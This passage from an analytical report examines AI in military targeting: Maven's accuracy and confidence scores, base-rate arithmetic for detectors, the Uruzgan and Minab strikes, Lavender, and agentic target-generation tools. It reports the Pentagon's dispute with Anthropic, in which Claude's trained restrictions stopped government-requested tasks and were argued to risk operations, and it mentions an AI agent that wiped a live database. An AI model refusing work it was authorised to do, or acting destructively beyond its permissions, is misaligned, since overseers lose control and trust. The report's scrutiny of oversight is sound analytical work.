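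The Pentagon argued that the law and the chain of command determine what the military may do, and that a contractor shouldn't be able to add its own conditions. It also argued that a model that refuses a task in the middle of an operation could get people killed. The June memorandum made this position general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

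On August 27, 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of the two designations and blocked the government-wide ban, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. But on September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

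According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority relied on how Anthropic enforces its rules. The company had trained restrictions into Claude that had already stopped the model from doing things government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defense system might "fail to engage". In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress had passed the law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage. She didn't think it covered an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

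The ruling decided whether Hegseth could exclude a supplier, not whether fully autonomous weapons are reliable or lawful, and it didn't change Directive 3000.09. Even a win for Anthropic would give the public only modest assurance, because the Pentagon can buy from a company that sets fewer conditions. Still, a restriction trained into a model has a practical effect that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" lacks, which is presumably why the Pentagon objected to it so strongly.

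Neither side's position would have affected the strike on the gray pickup. Anthropic's remaining condition on weapons concerned lethal autonomous warfare, and a person approved this strike. A company could meet such a condition and still supply the software that nominates the truck as a target.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the same panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't appear to have announced a decision by early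 December, so the September ruling is the latest on that designation.

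## Reconnaissance: checking what the machine reports

Suppose a tablet shows a gray pickup labeled "weapons transport, 91 percent". The label is only part of a positive identification, so people must check it before anyone may strike the truck. The value of each check depends on how often the software is wrong and whether the person or source used for the check is likely to make the same mistake.

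### From detection to identification

A detection starts with a sensor, often a video camera on a drone. The sensor's limits affect every later step. From 14,000 feet, a person appears as a small patch of pixels, and an infrared camera shows warm shapes without their colors.

A program called a classifier then compares each patch of the image with patterns it has learned, and scores how well the patch fits each category of object. It learns from labeled pictures, perhaps 10,000 of them for a single algorithm, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. A basic classifier can choose only among the categories in its training. If it has no category for ambulances, it may label an ambulance a truck and give that label a high score.

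The software draws a box on the screen only when the score passes a threshold that an engineer or user has set. In the Maven Smart System the box is yellow, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Lowering the threshold makes the software find more real targets but also raise more false alarms. Whoever sets it therefore decides before the mission whether missed targets or false alarms will be more common, and an analyst who sees only the boxes can't tell what that person chose.

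The analyst accepts, corrects or rejects the label. CSIS reports that analysts remain responsible for this step and that Maven makes it quick. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An analyst working that fast hardly provides a second opinion, even though their name goes on the record.

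Next, the analyst looks for a second source, such as an intercepted call, an informant or a different kind of sensor. That source has to concern the same object. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study for the American research organization CNA, describes cases in which a crew follows a threat vehicle, loses it among others and then follows a civilian vehicle by mistake. The crew then wrongly applies good intelligence about the first vehicle to the driver of the second. The study proposes software that would warn of such a swap. The team leader needed that warning after the drone lost the pickup for 40 minutes.

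People make a positive identification by judging all this against the commander's criteria. This requires more detail than ordinary analysis. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, points out that an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while a targeting officer may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. Pierson writes that, for targeting, people must validate a model's output across different sensors and conditions, and over time.

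Tanks are still easier to identify than fighters who dress as civilians. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint Staff study, contrasts the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where uniforms and military equipment made the enemy easier to recognize, with Afghanistan, where fighters wore no uniform and lived among civilians. US forces in Afghanistan came to rely more on self-defense as grounds for using force, which meant judging what people were doing or seemed about to do. In July 2002, an AC-130 gunship attacked a wedding party in Deh Rawud after observing fire from the ground. A classifier may recognize a rifle in an image, but determining why someone is firing it requires much more information than the image contains.

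### What a confidence score means

When the software gives a score of 91 percent, it will be right 91 times in 100 only if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that somebody has compared its scores with how often it was right and found that they match. Even then, the match holds only for images like those in the test. The scores of a model calibrated on desert roads in clear weather may be badly wrong in a wet forest.

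An experimental Air Force targeting program reported about 90 percent confidence in its results but was right only about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed in 2021. He called the program "confidently wrong", according to Air Force Times. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. He may be right, but that explanation would be little help to an analyst, who sees the confidence score but not the training data.

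Even a calibrated score would have a narrow meaning. The camera image can support the label "pickup truck", but "weapons transport" depends on a link to the night before. The 91 percent may refer to the truck's shape, the link, or some combination of the two. It doesn't show who is inside, and it isn't the probability that the truck is a lawful target, which depends on facts that no image contains.

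Pierson writes that the United States has limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty, so organizations fall back on manual review. Pierson regards this as an obstacle to using the technology and wants automated detection to become the default. But manual review seems sensible when nobody has explained what a score means. A commander could learn more than the score shows by asking how many of the last hundred boxes the model drew at that score, in that kind of terrain, were right.

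### How a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a detector scans 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. It flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. That is 90 fighters and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about 15 percent of the 585 people it flags are fighters.

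The same detector classified 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its maker could truthfully call it 95 percent accurate. But the share of its alarms that are right also depends on the *base rate*, the share of fighters among the people observed. If half the 10,000 were fighters, the detector would flag 4,500 of them and 250 others, and about 95 percent of its alarms would be right. If only ten were fighters, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be right. Special operations units looking for a few people in a town are usually much closer to the second case, so a test on pictures split evenly between fighters and others would make the detector look far more reliable than it would be in the field.

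A second check can help a great deal. Suppose it has the same error rates and is *independent*, meaning that a mistake in the first check does not make the same mistake more likely in the second. It would again flag as fighters 81 of the 90 fighters and about 25 of the 495 others, so about 77 percent of the people flagged by both checks would be fighters.

The calculation is easiest in odds. Before any check, the odds that a given person is a fighter are 1 to 99. The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a fighter as a non-fighter (90 percent divided by 5 percent), so an alarm multiplies the odds by 18, to 18 to 99. A second, independent alarm multiplies them by 18 again, to 324 to 99.

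A second check that shares the first one's weaknesses doesn't have this effect. Suppose both programs learned from the same pictures and both mistake a farmer with a long tool for a man with a rifle. If the second program confirms all 90 fighters but clears only one false alarm in five, its confirmation multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a fighter by just 1.25.

| Checks | Fighters still flagged | Others still flagged | Share who are fighters |
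|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| With an independent second check | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| With a check that clears one false alarm in five | 90 | 396 | 19% |
| With a check that repeats every error | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Most checks fall between full independence and pure repetition. Two analysts watching the same blurred video may both misread it for the same reason. An analyst who sees the software's label before looking at the picture may lean toward that label, a tendency researchers have measured in experiments on automation bias. Two informants may have heard the same rumor. An intercepted call is more independent of a video, unless the analyst searched for the call because of the video and then interpreted it in that light.

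Checking also increases the number of fighters missed. The independent second check dismissed nine fighters the detector had found, on top of the ten the detector missed. Raising the threshold has a similar effect. If a higher setting found 70 percent of the fighters and flagged 1 percent of the others, about 41 percent of the alarms would be right, but the detector would miss 30 fighters. A team that wants warning of an ambush might reasonably prefer the false alarms. For a strike, even 77 percent would mean that almost one in four people on the list was not a fighter, and I doubt many lawyers would call that reasonable certainty.

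Small error rates matter when the volume of data is large. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) reports that NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, spoke that year of using AI to sift through millions of detections a day. If 1 percent of a million daily detections are wrong, analysts have 10,000 errors to catch each day.

### Published accuracy figures

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and Air Force Times adds that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, a conventional force. The figures are now old, and a single accuracy rate doesn't separate missed objects from false alarms, so a commander can't use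 the 60 percent in the calculation above to work out how many of Maven's boxes were right.

Special operators had an earlier and worse experience. Kraus relates that the first units to receive Maven, in Somalia at the end of 2017, found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Early Maven was wrong at least half the time, but this detection makes a fair case for using such a tool to direct attention while leaving identification to a person.

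Accuracy also depends on the place. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan did so 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, because people there walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems. This matters more to special operations forces than to most other forces, because they may work in several countries in a year, often where nobody has collected training images.

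Newer figures are scarce. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no accuracy rate. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven has already helped improve the accuracy of the agency's models "to meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but the agency gives no figure either. The secrecy is deliberate. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years. Image recognition has advanced a great deal since 2024, and today's models are very probably more accurate than the published figures, but there is no public information on how much better they are at recognizing a particular kind of truck through dust.

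In a 2026 estimate from Ukraine, Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. His estimate covers missed targets, not false alarms, and his company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. He thought automatic targeting worked better in large offensives against targets that weren't hidden, but special operations forces rarely have such targets.

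Better image recognition wouldn't fix every error either. Software can correctly identify a building from its picture and still attach an outdated description to it. Stale data apparently led US forces to make the same mistake about a school in Minab, Iran.

### Raven Sentry and the problem of checking a prediction

Some reconnaissance software forecasts events instead of marking objects in images. In the last months of the American war in Afghanistan, the special operations task force there used one such tool, Raven Sentry, to predict insurgent attacks. White and Schogol's article does not give its success rate.

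A success rate for a tool that predicts attacks would be hard to interpret. If troops reinforce a town after a warning and no attack comes, the warning may have been false, or the insurgents may have seen the troops and stayed away. Analysts also can't check a prediction by zooming in on an image, as they can with a doubtful truck.

A forecast can be a sensible basis for deciding where to send a drone, but it can't identify anyone the drone then films. A crew that expects an attack on a particular road because of a forecast may look differently at the people there, even though nothing about those people has changed. Expectation had that effect in Uruzgan province in 2010, although it didn't come from software.

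### Uruzgan, February 2010

On February 21, 2010, a US Army Special Forces team and Afghan troops were searching the village of Khod. Before dawn, aircraft had detected vehicles a few miles away. Intercepted radio traffic suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack the team, and the ground commander came to believe that the vehicles, which were carrying more than 30 civilians, were part of that attack.

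A crew in Nevada followed the vehicles with a Predator drone. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reports that video analysts known as screeners, led by a civilian contractor, watched the same pictures at an Air Force special operations base in Florida. The screeners sent their findings to the crew by text chat. The crew passed them by radio to the team's air controller, who told the ground commander. The commander couldn't see the vehicles himself, and he could learn what the screeners knew only if the crew passed it on.

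Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* follows the information along this route. The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed the events from the military investigation's interviews and logs. At 5:34 a.m. the screeners reported a possible weapon, and the pilot relayed it at once. Two minutes later they reported a child, and the crew objected. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles. When they reported two children, he told the controller there were two "possible" children, though the chat messages, as a sergeant read them to the investigators, had no such qualifier.

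The crew read almost everything as support for their view. They took the lack of visible weapons to mean that the men were hiding them, and a stop for dawn prayers as a sign that they were Taliban. Later the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The lead screener wrote that they appeared to be leaving the area, and then that they were "too far away from blue forces [the Americans and their allies] to be flanking". The crew never passed this assessment on. The pilot told investigators that he had made the calls he thought were safest for the troops on the ground.

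The screeners reached a better conclusion than the crew, although they were watching the same video and were in one sense a poor second check. The check failed because the crew counted the screeners' agreement as confirmation and argued with their doubts. At one point the pilot remarked that he would make a radio call and then see that the screeners had said the same thing. A check that can only confirm leaves every false alarm in place, as in the last row of the table above.

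There was one more chance to prevent the strike after 8 a.m., when Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar, looked at the video and the reports. He saw no hostile act or hostile intent, was concerned about the children, and had a sergeant measure how far the vehicles were from the team, which was about eight miles. The staff agreed to have helicopters stop the vehicles so that troops could search them. The ground commander didn't know about this plan. He believed the enemy was surrounding him and cleared two other helicopters, which were already on their way, to attack.

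The helicopters fired missiles and rockets and stopped when a crew noticed brightly colored clothing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). By the official count, the attack killed up to 23 people and wounded 12. A member of the investigating team said the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometers from Khod when first sighted and about 15 kilometers away when the missiles struck.

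Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), he also faulted the command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. Four officers received reprimands and two received lesser admonishments. The US Air Force (2010) stressed that the report had found problems in both ground and air units, including the joint operations centers. The evidence supports that wider reading, because although the crew gave a distorted account, headquarters had the same video on a large screen all night and its night shift mostly just watched.

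By the four-part test, the ground commander had plenty of time, about three and a half hours, and full authority to refuse. He lacked information, and he didn't get it while he waited. McHale praised his patience and found that others had wasted it.

AI might have helped by continuously showing the vehicles' distance and direction to everyone involved, including a colonel at Bagram who pressed for a strike believing the vehicles were still approaching Khod. A small symbol on the video already showed their direction, but he missed it. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest alerts for civilians whom a crew focused on its target might overlook. The screeners had already given the pilot that warning themselves, and an automatic alert would have done no better if he had reported it the same way. To make a difference, it would have had to reach the ground commander directly.

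A shared display like Maven's could provide that direct route, but it could also show a wrong label to everyone at once. In the incident under investigation, the crew had begun to call the passengers "MAMs", for military-age males, and McHale recommended abolishing the term because it had come to imply hostility. Anyone who designs categories for a classifier must also choose whether to use such terms, and a box labeled "military-age male" would carry the same implication to every screen in the network.

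### When every source agrees

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in which nobody disagreed, unlike in Uruzgan, where a disagreement got lost. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. His men had been fighting for about 20 hours, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire.

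They fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos told his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his.

If three independent sources had the error rates in the invented example, their agreement would raise the odds to about 59 to 1, or a probability of 98 percent. Ramos had good reason to trust what he heard. But the intercepts, as he describes them, showed only that the enemy was near, not who the figures in the scopes were. They may also have led the snipers and gunners to expect the enemy there. The snipers and gunners, the other two sources, were tired men on the same ridgeline, looking for the same thing. For a reviewer, the number of sources behind an identification therefore matters less than what each could establish and whether each reported before hearing the others.

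Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision. A member of the Maven team went further in an interview with Manson, which Kraus quotes. He recalled a friendly-fire incident he had witnessed in 2011 and said that an algorithm would never have taken the shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The Air Force's program, which was confidently wrong, is fairly good evidence against the second claim.

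Ramos's more careful suggestion is plausible only if the software had been given information he didn't have, such as the exact positions of the other Rangers on the mountain. Every input he had pointed the same way, so software that combined only those inputs would have found no contradiction and would probably have reported high confidence.

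## Approving a strike on a machine's recommendation

After analysts identify a target, other people decide whether to strike it. Most never see the original video or hear the intercepted call. They work from a record that gives a name or location, a category such as "naval headquarters", and a summary of the evidence. American doctrine includes several checks that should stop a bad record from leading to a strike, and software now prepares much of the material used in those checks. On February 28, 2026, US forces struck an Iranian elementary school that their records still listed as a military site.

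### The checks before a strike

During *vetting*, analysts check the intelligence by asking whether the object matches its description and whether the location and evidence are still right. *Validation* then checks the target against the commander's objectives, the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own instructions on when and against whom it may use force. A lawful target can fail validation if destroying it no longer serves the plan.

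Staff also check the target against the *no-strike list*, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools and mosques. They make a *collateral damage estimate*, a forecast of the harm a particular weapon would do to civilians and their property. The public 2012 version of a Joint Chiefs instruction describes five levels of this estimate, from a quick look for civilian buildings nearby to a count of likely casualties. If the estimate is high, the decision goes to a more senior officer. The commander who holds strike authority decides, with advice from a lawyer.

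These checks depend on one another more than the list suggests. Planners estimating collateral damage look mainly at the people and buildings around a target and assume the target itself has been correctly identified. If a school is recorded as a barracks, they may count the families next door and leave out the pupils. The lawyer also usually advises on facts that someone else has established. A false identification that gets through vetting can therefore pass the later checks even when they are done properly. Vetting is optional under US doctrine, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, though a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a new campaign.

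Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had in recent years added teams that advise on the civilians around a target. The Pentagon's civilian harm program, launched in 2022, called for mapping civilians' locations in real time. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025.

Software is involved in most of this work. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, lists identifying objects, estimating collateral damage and assessing the results of strikes among the tasks that AI tools now support or perform. According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could carry out a strike, and a user can order the strike from the same screen. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders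 can also have the system list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance.

| Check | What it should establish | What software prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The intelligence is accurate and current | Combined imagery and reports, with summaries |
| Validation | The target is lawful and serves the plan | Target lists and a suggested order of priority |
| No-strike list | The place isn't protected | A map showing the civilian locations in its data |
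| Collateral damage estimate | The likely harm to civilians | The estimate, at least in part |
| Legal advice | The attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement | Not among the tasks that RUSI or CSIS lists |
| Commander's decision | Whether to strike, when and with what | Ranked options, and a means of sending the order |

Software can therefore influence the lawyer and the commander without doing their jobs, because it prepares what they read.

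### The school at Minab

The best-documented failure of these checks was a conventional strike. On the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

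The death tolls differ. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The Associated Press reports that the group's upper figure is 168. The prosecutor of Minab County announced a total of 156 in April, correcting an earlier figure of 168. Iranian state media gave a figure of at least 175 in the first weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by CNN's Cohen, quotes a later state media figure of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. The Airwars count is the best supported because its researchers checked the names against several sources.

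The Pentagon began investigating the school strike in March but had apparently not published its report by early December. In October, officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Public information about the causes comes mostly from unnamed officials. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article published by the Los Angeles Times and based partly on interviews with people directly involved in the investigation.

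By their account, the error began with an outdated label. The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, but by 2016 a fence and a separate entrance divided the school from the base, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly and appeared in Iranian business listings, but the American record still identified the building as a Guard facility. One person told the Washington Post in March that the building had been listed as a factory.

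In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the Modernized Integrated Database, the authoritative record from which the military develops targets. The Decoder reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates, and that its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody corrected the entry. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know it was a school.

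The targeting databases did contain a more general warning, which marked some Iranian records as out of date and due for review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes despite those warnings, and two said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts appeared inside the platform that staff used to develop targets. The reports don't say how many records carried a warning. If hundreds did, a warning wouldn't have made this building stand out, and the 2019 note would have been far more useful. Still, commanders had been told that some of their information was out of date, and they could have delayed those strikes until someone checked again.

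Reviewers had little time to check targets. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff used to need hours to list proposed targets and compare them with an operation's aims, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Reviewers then had to keep up with the faster pace. The New Indian Express, retelling the Bloomberg account, writes that confidence in the military label stayed high as the target moved from intelligence staff to imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. On that account, another reviewer reading the same record would have helped little.

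Most of the people who might have looked at different information were gone. Central Command's civilian harm team had fallen from ten people to one, and no one on the team reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and officials couldn't say whether it would have caught the error. A Pentagon office had been updating the no-strike lists, and Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that staff knew the lists were out of date. The work stopped when Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office, which has shrunk from more than 30 people to seven, according to a letter published by Rep. Crow's office (2026). A current list might have been the simplest safeguard, since no-strike lists are meant to protect schools, among other places.

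### What part the software played

No published account establishes that AI chose the school. Somebody had labeled the site as military years before the Pentagon had Maven, and staff entered it into the system along with many other possible targets. The Los Angeles Times reports only that the site then "emerged" as a recommended target for the first day, so it is unclear whether the software's ranking moved it up the list or planners would have put it there anyway.

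Early reports mostly cleared the technology. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error probably came from people, not new technology. The newspaper wrote that Claude, the Anthropic model built into Maven, "does not directly create targets" but helps intelligence officers find points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, goes further, arguing that AI would probably not have made this mistake because it could have compared old and new satellite images or searched the internet.

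Officials involved in the investigation later told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials didn't know where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify the target. One person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies.

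If this account is right, some staff were relying on a check that the software didn't perform at the time. A system without that check might have been safer if everyone had known it was missing, because somebody might then have looked at a recent photograph. "Human error" accurately describes the old label and the missing update, but it is a less adequate description of the days before the strike, when the software affected how fast people worked and what they thought they could leave to it. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers, which also suggests more than one cause.

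Special operations forces could make the same mistake about a person and would be less likely to notice it. A satellite photograph can show that a military building now has a playground, but not that a man stopped carrying messages for a militia four years ago. If his name stays in a database, software that maps associates will keep connecting other people to him, and each new connection may look like fresh evidence.

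### How much time a reviewer has

The Minab target was one of many. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said US forces used Maven in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. That averages about 340 a day. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven existed.

Nobody has published how many people reviewed these targets or how long they spent, so these figures are only illustrative. If 20 reviewers each worked a 12-hour shift without breaks and divided 1,000 targets among them, they would have 14.4 minutes for each target. Five reviewers would have 3.6 minutes. If two people had to check every target separately, these times would halve. A single commander who approved all 1,000 in one shift would have 43 seconds for each. By comparison, a commander approving ten raids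 a night, the pace of Task Force 714 in Iraq in 2006, would have 72 minutes for each raid.

The calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because staff had already reviewed many of the first-day targets. Albergotti reports that the Minab compound was probably on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades and military lawyers had examined, and that reviewers would normally check such targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 targets needed only a five-minute recheck. Twenty reviewers would then have a reasonable 52 minutes for each of the other 200, but five reviewers could not finish the rechecks in one shift.

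An earlier review becomes less reliable as it ages. The school was apparently the kind of target that would have been reviewed quickly. Reviewers who saw an established military site and an old image would have had little reason to spend longer on it, and a recently discovered target might well have received more attention. A sensible recheck would therefore start with the date of the newest evidence, before anyone relied on the target having been on a list for years.

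### Whether AI frees time for judgment

Supporters of these tools argue that staff waste most of their time on work that requires no judgment. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If software collects the data, they can spend their time thinking about the targets. Planning daily air missions, for example, now runs on a 72-hour timeline. CSET, the Georgetown center that studied the 18th Airborne Corps, argues that decision-support software could make such work faster and less labor-intensive while preserving quality and human judgment.

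Cukor's figures show when this would be true. The 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match an older targeting cell of about 2,000. If the older cell covered 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, it had 24 hours of labor per target, and 3 percent of that is 43 minutes of analysis. At the same pace, the Corps's 20 people would have only 14.4 minutes per target, even if software did all their collecting. Restoring the 43 minutes would take 60 people, still far fewer than 2,000.

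The percentages are a colonel's rough impression, and not every member of the old cell analyzed targets, so 60 is too uncertain to serve as a staffing recommendation. Still, software frees time for judgment only if commanders keep enough of the staff and don't use the whole gain to strike more targets. In Iran, they struck far more. Klare reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, described the benefit as letting leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Faster decisions can protect troops from a mobile missile launcher that is about to fire, but they help much less against a building that has stood in the same place for more than a decade.

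Staff could spend some of the time that software saves on checking targets. Stanley told the conference that he wants people and machines to catch each other's mistakes. Targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing military records with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Such a comparison might have worked at Minab, because the school was easy to find in public sources. It would work less well for a safe house or a courier, because public sources usually have no record of them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, supports military AI but told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. There may therefore be too few experienced people to do this checking.

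### The claims about Lavender

The starkest public claims about hurried approval come from Israel's bombing campaign in Gaza, again a conventional operation. Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, published by +972 Magazine. They said a system called Lavender scored Gaza's residents by their likely connection to the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. At one point, they said, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, by their account, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and called himself a "stamp of approval".

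The Israeli army denied this, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the legal conditions.

The two sides may partly be describing the same software, since a database that cross-references sources can also produce a ranking. They disagree mainly about what officers did with the results. Outsiders can't settle this without the army's records, and the officers spoke anonymously. If those records became available, the army's own standard of independent examination would be enough to judge the practice, because nobody can independently examine a person's file in 20 seconds.

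Abraham's sources also said that a manual check of several hundred names had found the system right about 90 percent of the time, and that the permission followed from this result. Applied to 37,000 names, a 10 percent error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. The 90 percent figure is useful because it measures the share of flagged people who really belonged to the group. It is also a good reason to examine each name, because checking a sample gives an estimate of how many names on the full list are wrong but doesn't identify all of them.

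### AI agents that offer targets within seconds

In 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of tools built on AI agents. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". It also says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The network's partners include the regional command that leads the boat strikes.

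The assurance depends on what "select" means. If agents go through thousands of reports and present three options, the commander selects from those three after the agents have already set aside everything else. A careful commander would ask to see what they left out. The release doesn't describe how the options display their sources or the age of the evidence, which would have been the important detail at Minab. It promises rigorous testing but gives no results.

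Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports enthusiasm and some worry inside the department. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, said he had seen such systems compress weeks of analysis into an afternoon. He also pointed to a company whose agent wiped a live database, and thought the danger was a confident agent that keeps no log, with nobody accountable for its decisions. A Pentagon intelligence security official who doesn't work on Agent Network said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge, and the outlet adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

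Generating options in seconds doesn't shorten the time needed to check each one. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to review the evidence for a target, a system that proposes a new target every minute will produce ten for each one the lawyer can review. The commander then has to let the queue grow, find more lawyers or accept quicker reviews, and only quicker reviews have no immediate drawback.

### Varying oversight with risk

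One approach is to give every target some human review and concentrate the effort on the doubtful ones. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, which Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff wrote at the Army War College and published through West Point, proposes a formula for doing this. It starts from the problem that satellites and software might produce thousands of detections in a few seconds, far more than analysts could inspect one by one.

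The proposed solution is a *fuzzy logic controller*, a program that applies rules to levels such as "low", "moderate" and "high" without sharp boundaries between them. Its inputs would be the software's confidence that a target exists, the choice of weapon, the likelihood of harming civilians or friendly troops, and the commander's tolerance for risk on that mission. These would determine which steps a person must verify and which the software may complete alone. A person would always perform the final validation and authorize the strike. Under the proposal, analysts would also spot-check raw images without cues from the software, to find targets it misses.

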